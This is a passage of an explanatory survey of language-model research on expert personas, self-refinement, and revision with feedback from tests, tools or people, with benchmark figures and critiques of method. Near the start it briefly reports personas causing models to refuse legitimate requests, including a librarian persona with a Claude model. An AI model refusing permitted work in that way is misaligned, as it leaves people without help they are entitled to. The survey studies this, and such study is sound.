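The long persona included a direct instruction to keep "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", so some of the gain came from that instruction. The persona also included an instruction to avoid refusing harmless requests, but Hu and colleagues did not test whether the model followed it, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. In most cases the model being tested also judged whether its own answer was a refusal, which makes the figures less reliable.

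The R1-trained models refused almost no requests under any persona. Hu and colleagues conclude that the R1 training had erased the models' earlier safety training, so the persona had nothing to strengthen. But they cut answers off at 256 tokens, and a reasoning model may need more than that to reach a refusal.

Personas can also cause unwanted refusals, as the librarian persona did with Claude Opus 4.8. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals of legitimate requests in 16 models given personas based on gender, race, religion or disability. Some personas increased these refusals in some models, but the effect was smaller in more capable models. The choice of model and task had a large effect, and the researchers think earlier work overestimated the role of personas.

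### Whether personas interfere with recall

Hu and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the mixed results. Models learn facts mainly in their first round of training, on large amounts of text, and learn to follow instructions and adopt roles in later training. A persona might strengthen the behaviour learned later but weaken recall of facts. Longer personas both increased refusals and lowered MMLU scores, which fits this explanation.

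The MMLU results fit less well. Llama's score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, but a model that had lost access to its knowledge would still get about 25% by guessing. The lower score suggests that the persona pushed the model towards particular answer letters, a bias similar to those Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3.

The scoring method would detect such a push. Like Salewski and colleagues, Hu and colleagues took the most probable letter as the answer. They considered this a purer measure of knowledge, since a model can't lose points for bad formatting. But that letter can differ from the answer the model would write. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that medical personas reduced the agreement between the two by about 20 points in some smaller models on routine medical cases.

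Hu and colleagues also used a "helpful assistant" persona, not an expert one, for the social science questions and MMLU's miscellaneous group. In their main table, Qwen's entire loss came from these two groups, while its science and humanities scores were the same with and without an expert persona. This conflicts with their statement that personas lowered accuracy in all four groups. Some of Llama's loss may have come from replacing its usual system prompt, since deleting that prompt without adding a persona lowered its score by 4.4 points.

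The explanation also doesn't clearly predict on which open-ended tasks a persona should lower scores. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in reasoning to better structure and the loss in mathematics to weaker logical reasoning, but both tasks need structure and logical reasoning. A better test would have the models write out their answers to factual questions and compare a persona with a role-free text of the same length. Until someone runs that test, interference with recall is only one possible cause of the lower scores.

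### Choosing when to use a persona

If personas help with some requests and hurt with others, a system could use them selectively. PRISM does this by training the model on its own answers:

1. The model writes requests that might suit each of 12 personas.
2. It answers each request with and without the persona.
3. It compares the two answers twice, in both orders. The persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times.
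4. A small classifier, called a gate, learns to predict from the request whether the persona's answer will win.
5. A small set of added weights, called an adapter, learns to produce the winning answers without the persona in the prompt.

For each new request, PRISM's gate either switches on the adapter, which contains the trained-in persona behaviour, or leaves the original model unchanged, rather than switching between two prompts.

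For Qwen, this raised the MT-Bench average from 7.56 to 7.76 and kept MMLU accuracy at 71.7%. The refusal rate rose to 63.7%, an increase about half as large as the one from the persona prompt. Llama's MT-Bench average also improved, but its refusal rate did not. For the R1-trained models, the gate sent more than 97% of requests to the unchanged model.

The gate learns which answers the model prefers, and these may not be the correct ones. In an earlier version, the model rated each answer separately. Mistral preferred the mathematician persona's answers in 68 of 100 cases, even though an independent judge found that the persona lowered Mistral's mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10. Hu and colleagues attributed this to a preference for longer answers and switched to comparing each pair of answers in both orders. That should reduce the bias, but the model may still prefer a wrong answer if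 it doesn't recognise the error.

### Caution and correctness

In medical triage, a persona can change how cautious a model's answers are without improving the model's judgement. Abdullahi and colleagues asked five medical models whether patients should stay home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. Emergency doctor and emergency nurse personas raised accuracy on emergency cases by up to about 20 points, but often lowered it on routine cases by about 10 points.

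These personas also made the models label more cases as emergencies, which could explain both results. The emergency cases were patients with suspected strokes, most of whom presumably needed urgent care. This tendency would improve the models' answers for such patients and worsen them for routine ones, even if the models were no better at telling the two apart.

Three doctors, all co-authors of the paper, then compared answers without knowing which had come from a medical persona. When they were at least 50% confident in a judgement about safety, they preferred the medical persona's answer 77.5% of the time. But they reported low confidence in 95.9% of their judgements about reasoning quality. If even doctors struggle to judge a model's reasoning, a high score from an LLM judge is weak evidence that the reasoning is good.

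A persona is a reasonable choice when a user wants a particular tone, format, vocabulary or level of caution, and can check that the facts are still correct. A higher judged score does not show that an answer contains fewer errors or that the model has become more capable. It also may not show that the persona was necessary, because none of these experiments compared an expert persona with a plain request for the same qualities, such as "Be cautious and list the warning signs".

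## Revising an answer without new information

In self-refinement, also called intrinsic self-correction, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answer without outside information. The second pass uses the same information as the first, so any improvement has to come from rereading the answer.

### The loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, described the standard version, in which one model does every step under different prompts:

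1. The model drafts an answer to the request.
2. The model rereads the request and the draft, and writes a critique.
3. The model rewrites the draft, with all the earlier drafts and critiques in its prompt.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the critique signals that no more changes are needed, or until a set number of rounds is over. The experiments allowed at most four.

Suppose the request is for a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N. The draft adds them one at a time. The critique is that this is slow and that the formula N(N + 1)/2 would be faster, and the rewrite uses the formula.

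Madaan and colleagues wanted critiques to name a specific fault and a specific fix. When ChatGPT had to rewrite reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with vague ones and 0 with none. The first rounds of revision usually helped most. On a task that involved making code run faster, the average score across three models rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after the first round, 27.9 after the second and 28.8 after the third.

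### Fixed and spoiled answers

A revision can spoil a right answer as well as fix a wrong one. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

$$\text{new accuracy} = A(1-h) + (1-A)r$$

Suppose revision fixes a fraction $r = 0.20$ of wrong answers and spoils a fraction $h = 0.03$ of right ones. Out of 1,000 questions, a model that starts with 500 right gains 100 and loses 15, so its accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.585. A model that starts with 900 right gains 20 and loses 27, so its accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.893. Revision breaks even at a starting accuracy of $r/(r+h)$, which is 0.87 here. Above that, it lowers accuracy, even though it is far more likely to fix a given wrong answer than to spoil a given right one.

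Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, applied this accounting to 29 open models. The results for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft reasoning model, come close to the invented example:

| Test | First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corr2Cause (inferring causes from correlations) | 64.2% | 213 of 805 (26.5%) | 49 of 1,441 (3.4%) | 71.5% |
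| GSM8K (school word problems) | 92.5% | 27 of 99 (27.3%) | 31 of 1,220 (2.5%) | 92.2% |

The model corrected wrong answers and spoiled correct ones at similar rates on both tests, but its score rose seven points on one and did not improve on GSM8K, where the net loss of four answers could be chance. About half of the first attempts on GSM8K hit a token limit before the reasoning had finished, so some of the corrections there may have come from a second chance to finish.

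*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a study by Li (2026) in which weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose remaining errors were deeper. If that holds generally, $r$ falls as $A$ rises, and revision stops helping at a lower $A$ than the formula gives for a fixed $r$.

The wording of the request also changes $r$ and $h$. Zhang tried five revision prompts with 11 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, and prompts that pushed harder for a change increased the number of spoiled answers more than the number of fixed ones.

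A system might avoid the damage by revising only when a revision is likely to help. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict this from the first answer. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised everything and 86.0% when a classifier chose which answers to revise. But on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using its classifier left the score at 56.1%. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that the training and test data were kept separate in every case.

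### Two opposite findings from 2023

Madaan and colleagues reported that self-refinement improved scores by about 20 points on average, over seven tasks and three OpenAI models of the time. The average covered very different results, as four of GPT-4's tasks show:

| Task | What the score measures | First answer | After self-refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | How often graders preferred this version | 25.4 | 74.6 |
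| Writing a sentence with up to 30 given concepts | Share of concepts included | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Speeding up code | Share of programs made faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School word problems | Right answers | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Revision hardly improved the mathematics answers because the critiques missed most of the errors. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of its mathematics answers, although only about 75% were right.

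Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues found that revision lowered accuracy on reasoning questions (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, 2023). They asked each model to answer a question, then review and revise its answer up to twice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before revision, after one round and after two.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA (everyday reasoning, multiple choice) |
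|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 75.1 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 38.1 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 79.5 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 → 88.0 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 81.5 → 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0 → 43.5 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 37.5 → 36.5 |

Every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, so chance could explain drops of one to three points but not drops of 25 points.

In one of the paper's examples, a man eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and yogurts are on sale at four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75. When the next prompt told it to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake where there was none. That prompt implies that something is wrong, but a neutral prompt, which told GPT-4 Turbo that its answer could be either correct or incorrect, still lowered its accuracy on both tests. The prompt "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide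 an explanation" lowered its accuracy on GSM8K by half a percentage point, which is one question out of 200.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was right. Earlier papers had reported gains on the same tests, but their procedures used the answer key to stop the model from revising correct answers, which makes $h$ zero.

### How both findings can hold

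The tasks differed in how easily a model can critique its own answer. It can check whether a sentence contains a given word by looking for the word, and it can nearly always find something to add to a dull reply. But checking a solution to a word problem takes much the same reasoning as solving it, and a model that misread the problem once may well misread it again.

Some of the first prompts were also weak. In the task with up to 30 concepts, the original first prompt did not clearly ask for every concept, but the critique prompt asked which ones were missing. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and added an instruction to the first prompt to include every concept. The first attempt then included 81.8% of the concepts, compared with 67.0% after self-refinement in the original paper, so the original gain apparently came from making the task clear. Self-refinement after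 the improved prompt lowered the share to 75.1%.

A weak first answer may also explain the largest gain in Zhang's GSM8K tests, where Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 17.4% to 43.0% when it revised its answers. In Pushkin and colleagues' exemplar experiment, described earlier, the same model scored 67.3% on GSM8K when given only the problem. Whatever caused Zhang's low first score, a tester could have gained more by improving the first attempt than by asking for a revision.

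The third difference is in the scoring. GPT-4's two scores for conversation are the shares of comparisons that each version won, so they add up to 100. If revision had made no difference, each version would have won about 50%. The revised replies did about 25 points better than that, but the paper counts the whole 49.2-point gap between the two scores as improvement. Preference scores like this one also raise the 20-point average. Graders may have liked the revised replies partly because they were fuller.

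### What each kind of experiment can show

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts experiments on revision by what information the model has and when it gets it.

| Design | What happens | What a gain shows |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The same model drafts and revises with the same information, and the first prompt is as good as the tester can make it | The model can correct itself |
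| Fair, with outside information | Revision uses a tool or source that could not easily have improved the first answer | Outside information helps the model correct good first answers |
| Unfair | The first prompt lacks instructions or sources that the revision gets | The whole procedure may be useful, but the model may not have corrected itself |
| Oracle | The procedure consults the answer key | Nothing about practical use, where no key exists |

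Kamoi and colleagues counted Self-Refine as intrinsic self-correction but judged its first prompts weak. Some examples in those prompts had labels that were wrong for the task. After setting aside unfair and oracle designs, they found no major study up to May 2024 in which a model successfully corrected itself on general tasks using prompts alone.

The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name with a separate question. In the puzzle Game of 24, finding a way to combine four numbers to make 24 can take many attempts, but checking a solution takes one line of arithmetic.

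### Newer models on checkable tasks

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested this explanation on newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), and the results mostly support it. In one task, the model had to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula was true. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong.

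On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems, revision changed 12.75% of Haiku's answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, lowering its score from 35.0% to 34.5%. Gemini corrected 4.0% of its answers and made 2.9% wrong, raising its score from 84.0% to 85.1%. Revision tended to help more on the parts of BBEH where two language models rated answers as easier to check.

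Stav and colleagues also found gains on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but these are weaker evidence of self-correction. DeepSeek V3.1's score on the multiple-choice questions rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, even though it corrected only 17% of its wrong answers and changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones. The score rose because most of its first answers were wrong, so it corrected more answers than it spoiled. If the second answers were unrelated to the first, the two rates would add up to 100%. They add up to 80%, so DeepSeek was apparently not far from answering these questions afresh.

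The experiment did not compare revision with other ways to use the same amount of computation, such as independent retries. Some of the gain on the logic task may therefore come from more reasoning rather than from checking.

### Finding errors and fixing them

A failed revision can mean that the model didn't identify what was wrong or that it couldn't fix it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes in *RefineBench*. They collected 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law essays and mathematics questions, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and an answer passed only if it met every criterion. Each of the 34 models gave a first answer and could revise it up to four times.

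Revision without help changed pass rates by −2.5 to +2.6 points. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models on its own, under three conditions.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro received before revising | First answer | After one revision | After the fifth turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| The full checklist | 29.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| The criteria that its last answer had failed | 29.5% | 76.4% | 94.7% |

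The full checklist didn't identify which criteria the answer had failed, yet Gemini's pass rate still more than doubled. Lee and colleagues conclude that some models can revise well but fail to identify what to revise. In another test, models that received only half of the criteria dealt well with the problems they had been told about but still struggled with the rest.

However, the checklist probably revealed more than where the errors were. Lee and colleagues generated it from a reference answer for most problems, so a criterion could contain part of the solution. For example, a criterion such as "Does the response conclude that the contract is void?" would reveal the correct conclusion. Gemini also received the checklist only after its first answer, which makes this an unfair design in Kamoi's sense. It might have scored about 70% on its first answer if it had received the checklist at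 the start. RefineBench therefore shows that Gemini could make the changes once it had the grading criteria, but gives less precise evidence on whether it could have fixed an error after learning only where it was.

The unaided results also varied by field. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law, where a second reading might reveal an issue that the first essay left out, but most models gained little in science and mathematics.

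*FinLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar lack of improvement in financial analysis. Eight non-reasoning models had to answer questions comparing two companies' quarterly reports, cite passages and write short programs for the calculations. In the revision condition, each model critiqued its answer on completeness, evidence, numerical consistency and use of financial knowledge, then rewrote it.

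On a 15-point scale, GPT-4o's score fell from 13.7 to 13.5 with revision. The other models' scores changed by between −0.8 and +0.1, with the two smallest models losing the most. GPT-4o was also the judge, though its overall scores agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 50 answers. The only clear improvement was in the share of GPT-4o's programs that ran without errors, which rose from 26.3% to 29.8%. Only the programs were revised using outside information, since the software ran each one and reported the result.

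### Reflection inside reasoning traces

Reasoning models already do something like self-refinement in their traces, the text they write before the final answer. These traces often contain phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me check". A separate request to revise may therefore repeat a check the model has just made.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much these checks contribute. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every place where a trace reached a possible final answer, and people who inspected a sample agreed with 94% of the marks. Everything after the first such answer counted as reflection.

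More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. The share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly under 2%. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. That gain is small for the number of tokens used, but all eight models improved, whereas separate rounds of revision often lower scores. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

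This definition excludes corrections a model makes before it reaches any answer, such as fixing a slip halfway through a calculation. Kang and colleagues count these as part of the first attempt. Their results show that reasoning models rarely overturn a complete answer, but do not show how often they correct a step before reaching one.

Kang and colleagues also asked why models improve when they train on traces full of reflection. They trained two small models on traces that stopped at the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the longest traces than after training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for only 0.3, so the models hardly learned to correct themselves.

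Reasoning models did only slightly better than others at revising their answers in RefineBench. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B gained 1.4 points over five turns, while the ordinary version lost 1.6. OpenAI's o1 lost 0.2, and GPT-5 gained 1.6 by the last turn. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 70% fewer reasoning tokens after its first turn, and in one example it spent a later turn confirming that its earlier answer was logically consistent. More thinking per turn generally raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores but did not make its revisions more useful.

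*Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested models on open-ended tasks, including writing test questions without copying existing ones. Pass rates rose after reflection in every model, but 85% of the attempts repeated the same type of failure as before. Reasoning models did no better than the others. In one trace, o4-mini restated the rule against copying while choosing an existing question, evidently without detecting that it was breaking the rule.

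### Training models to revise

Training might make a model good at revising even if prompts don't. SCoRe (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) teaches self-correction over two or more turns using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. After training, the model doesn't need an answer key to revise.

*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor called PASR, which trains a model to revise while it is still writing. During training, PASR compares each answer that contains revisions with several ordinary answers to the same question. The model earns 1 point if its answer is clearly better than their average, loses 1 if it is clearly worse, and loses half a point if there is little difference. These points are added to rewards for accuracy and format. They correspond to the terms of the fixed-and-spoiled formula, with an extra penalty for revisions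 that make little difference.

On ten tests, PASR raised Qwen3-8B's average score by 8.2 points with 41.6% fewer tokens, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 55.9 to 61.7. When Han and colleagues described the revision format to Qwen2.5-7B in a prompt instead of training it, its average fell to 40.2. In their own runs of SCoRe, a rival method, Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from 55.9 to 48.2, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 60.9 to 64.0. But they chose the models and tests for these runs.

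It isn't clear how much of PASR's gain comes from correcting errors. For Qwen2.5-7B, two of the ten tests account for about four fifths of the gain. One is MMLU, where the score rose from 46% to 75%. But in Hu and colleagues' persona experiment, described earlier, the same model scored 71.7% on MMLU with no persona or special training, under a different scoring method. The untrained model may therefore have lost points in Han's test for reasons such as answer format, which reinforcement learning could correct without making the model better at finding its own mistakes.

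## Revising an answer with outside feedback

When a model rereads its own answer, it often fails to identify whether anything is wrong. External feedback from a test, a tool, a person or another model can provide that information. It can also reveal part of the answer, so interpreting a higher score requires knowing what feedback the model received between attempts.

### From "try again" to the full correction

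Suppose a user asks for a program that averages a list of numbers. The draft divides the sum by the number of items, so it crashes when the list is empty. The table orders the possible feedback by how much information it gives the model.

| Feedback | Example | Would a real user have it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Try again" | The same request after every answer, right or wrong | Always, but it contains no information about the answer |
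| Right or wrong | "That is wrong." | Only if the user can check the answer |
| A failing test | "For an empty list, expected 0, got a division error." | Often in programming, if someone has written the test |
| An explained error | "You divide by the length without checking for an empty list." | Sometimes, from a colleague or another model, either of which may be mistaken |
| The full correction | The repaired program | Rarely, and a user who had it would not need the model |

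Most people who ask a question can't judge whether the answer is correct, because they don't already know it. There are exceptions, such as a password, which they can check by trying to open the file.

Feedback is easier to get in programming because the tools produce it automatically. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists what some of these tools report. A compiler gives the type and location of an error. A unit test, which checks one piece of behaviour, can show the expected and actual results. A static analyser inspects code without running it and identifies any rule the code breaks.

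*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a system called FLARE that estimates which lines of a program are most likely to be faulty before the model revises it. Its premise is that test failures are too coarse, and a model's own critiques too general, to show where the fix belongs.

### Oracle feedback and guessing

Oracle feedback, which draws on the answer key, can raise a score without any reasoning. Suppose a model answers 300 questions with four options each and gets 180 right, or 60%. The tester tells it which 120 answers are wrong. On each of those, the model rules out its first choice and guesses among the other three, which gets 40 more right on average. If the tester again marks the wrong answers, guessing between the two remaining options on the other 80 gets another 40 right on average. The last 40 questions then have only the correct option left.

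| Retries | Model that starts at 60% | Model that guesses from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Neither model learned anything about the subject. For a first accuracy $A$ and $m$ options per question, guessing by elimination gives

$$\text{accuracy after } j \text{ retries} = A + (1-A)\,\frac{j}{m-1}$$

A model shows skill at revising only if it beats this figure.

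Some published gains are barely larger than guessing would produce, and some are smaller. Huang and colleagues used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, as earlier papers had done, and allowed up to two revisions. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. The questions have five options, so using the two revisions to guess among the untried options would have given 75.8 + 24.2 × 2/4 = 87.9%. GPT-4 rose from 82.0% to 85.5%, while guessing would have given 91.0%. It corrected about 7 of its 36 wrong answers, and guessing would have corrected about 18.

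GSM8K consists of school word problems with no answer options to eliminate. When the answer key was used to keep correct answers from being revised, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, so some of its second attempts must have been correct. Without the key, revision slightly lowered its score, and a user who doesn't know the answer has no key to check against.

### Reflexion

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a model write itself a note after each failed attempt about what went wrong and what to do next. The model then tried again with up to three of its most recent notes in the prompt. The feedback that triggered each note differed by task, which affects what the results show.

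On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the program compared each answer with the answer key (oracle feedback), and the model retried only the questions it had got wrong. The accuracy of GPT-4 with a search tool rose from 39% to 51% on 100 questions. As a control, Shinn and colleagues had the model retry failed questions without writing notes. It solved none of them, which suggests that the gain did not come from extra attempts alone and that the notes helped.

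On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the model reflected if it had repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or had taken more than 30 actions. A real user could apply this simple rule. The model completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials, a rate 22 percentage points higher than without reflection.

For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own per problem, and the computer ran them. GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar set. The quality of the tests probably explains the difference. Programs that passed all of the model's tests were still wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. Revision stopped as soon as the tests passed, so those wrong programs became final answers.

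Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with both tests and notes. With tests alone it stayed at 60%, and with notes alone it fell to 52%, apparently because it kept editing programs that already worked. Eight points is four problems, so these differences could be due to chance.

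The method did not help StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, which scored 26% on HumanEval with or without it. It also failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials without improvement.

### Repair or a fresh attempt

Repairing a program takes at least as much computation as writing a new one, so a fair test compares repair with the same number of independent attempts. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Code Llama. The model wrote a program and, if the program failed the problem's tests, explained the failure and wrote a repaired version. The baseline was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent programs passes the tests.

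When GPT-4 attempted 300 problems from the APPS programming benchmark, how it divided its attempts between new programs and repairs mattered more than whether it made repairs at all. Ten initial programs with up to one repair each (at most 20 programs) had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs. Two initial programs with up to ten repairs each (at most 22 programs) had a pass rate 0.97 times that of 22 independent programs. Olausson and colleagues suggest that starting with more programs makes it more likely that one is close enough to correct to be worth repairing.

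Repair did better on hard problems. On competition-level problems, it raised GPT-3.5's success rate by up to 34% relative to independent attempts. This comparison counted programs, which slightly favours repair because it ignores the text of the explanations. A separate comparison that counted every token found the same overall trends.

The tests that triggered repairs also decided the final score, so the pass rates are oracle results. The comparison is still fair because the independent programs went through the same tests.

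Better explanations made repair much more effective. When a stronger model explained the faults in programs by Code Llama or GPT-3.5, repair beat both independent attempts and the weaker model's own repairs at every budget. Olausson and colleagues then recruited 16 people to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, and measured how often GPT-4's repairs passed.

| Who explained the error | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All problems |
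|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.6% | 19.3% | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| A person | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.7% | 52.6% |

Only 2 of the 80 human explanations contained more than a single line of code, so they rarely gave GPT-4 code to copy. But they were more often correct than GPT-4's own explanations. On a quick reading, 7 of the 80 from people were obviously inaccurate, compared with 32 of 80 from GPT-4. So GPT-4 could fix many faults that it couldn't diagnose, which fits Gemini 2.5 Pro's large gains in RefineBench once it was given the criteria its answers had failed.

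Feedback from other copies of the same model also seems to work less well than a majority vote over the same number of responses. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers to GSM8K problems. They scored 83.0% after two rounds and nine responses in total, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. Kamoi and colleagues recommend that papers on revision include this kind of comparison, either with a vote or with a program that picks the best of several answers.

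### Tests that a model writes for real software

A user who reports a bug in a large program seldom has a test that would show whether a fix works. The model could write one, but if it overlooks empty lists when it fixes the bug, it may overlook them again in the test, and the faulty fix would then pass.

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduced this risk by dividing the work between two agents (models that use tools in a loop). The first reads the bug report and writes a test without seeing any fix. The second writes a fix and can revise it up to five times if the test fails, but can't change the test. For a bug in Django, a web framework, the first fix checked an input's type only if the input was non-empty. The test failed because it used an empty list, and the second agent then corrected the condition.

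The table shows the percentage of bugs resolved in two sets of real software issues, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. The scores come from hidden official tests.

| Source of the test | GPT-5.6, Verified | GPT-5.6, Pro | Qwen-3.5-35B, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 81.5 | 61.6 | 61.2 |
| Written by Qwen | not tested | not tested | 57.3 |
| Written by GPT-5.6 | 85.7 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
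| Official tests (oracle) | 89.7 | 73.4 | 69.4 |

Qwen did worse with its own tests than with none. A sound test fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference fix, and Qwen wrote one for only 22.2% of issues, compared with 87.8% for GPT-5.6. An unsound test can reject a correct fix and lead the agent to break it. After Tao and colleagues trained Qwen to write tests, it wrote sound ones for 62.2% of issues, and feedback from those tests raised the original repair agent's score to 64.1%. These gains include the benefit of extra computation, because the experiment did not give the no-test condition the same amount.

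Giving the agent the official tests raised its score on Pro by 11.8 points, while giving it tests that GPT-5.6 wrote itself raised the score by 0.7. Tao and colleagues think that one generated test covers too little of what the issue requires, because the typical Pro issue has three official tests for the missing behaviour, compared with one for the typical Verified issue. A developer who gave the agent the official tests would report that it resolves 73.4% of issues, but it would resolve only about 62% of such issues for a user who doesn't have those tests.

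### Good feedback that models fail to use

If poor feedback were the only obstacle, a model with accurate and detailed feedback should eventually correct nearly everything. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested this with five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and multiplication. After each wrong answer the model received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds. There were three kinds of feedback:

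1. A statement that the answer was wrong.
2. The model's own analysis of its error, written with access to the correct answer.
3. An analysis by GPT-4.1 mini, also written with access to the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution.

A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The program retried only wrong answers, so accuracy could not fall.

More detailed feedback helped. With GPT-4.1 mini's analysis as feedback, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. That was 26.7 points higher, or eight more of the 30 problems, than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA it scored 96.5%, 10.6 points higher than with the simplest feedback.

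The GPQA result implies that right-or-wrong feedback raised Maverick's accuracy to only about 86% in ten rounds. With the usual four options, guessing at random and eliminating each wrong choice would have reached 100% after three retries. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues saw the same shortfall on other multiple-choice tests, where models often kept choosing one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out.

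Even with the best feedback, every model levelled off below the score it would have reached by using all the sound feedback. The best models remained 15 to 25 points short on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA. A separate model, o4-mini, classified the Claude models' remaining errors by cause, and human checkers agreed with it on 96% of a sample. Depending on the task and model, it attributed 63% to 100% of the errors to a failure to use clear, accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback.

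Jiang, Zhang and colleagues then tested several explanations:

| Possible cause | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Compared the probability of the first answer's tokens with later success | No significant correlation |
| Familiar subjects | Compared Wikipedia page views for the people and things in the questions with accuracy | No consistent pattern |
| Long solutions | Compared the number of reasoning steps with failure to correct | Minimal correlation |
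| Stubborn questions | Checked whether different models failed on the same ones | Little overlap |

Adding more randomness with each round barely helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed helped more, but the models still stayed below their targets. On multiple-choice questions, this method again works partly by elimination.

The study calls these errors "feedback resistance", but the term may cover two different problems. A model can ignore a correction, or it can accept the correction but lack the skill to carry it out. The results on one task look more like missing skill. The task required multiplying decimal numbers by the rules of base 16, and no model scored above 20% in ten rounds, though both Claude models became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication.

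### Exact feedback on simple rules

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose tasks in which correcting a draft takes little knowledge. The model had to write a text of an exact length containing certain phrases, put required words in set positions, or follow rules about its sentences. A program checked each draft and reported every remaining violation, such as how many words to add or delete. Any user could get this feedback, because checking a draft requires only the request, not an answer key.

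Each of 19 models attempted 480 cases of each type, with up to eight revisions. The table shows how often six of these models ended with a draft that met every requirement.

| Model | Exact length | Required words | Sentence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
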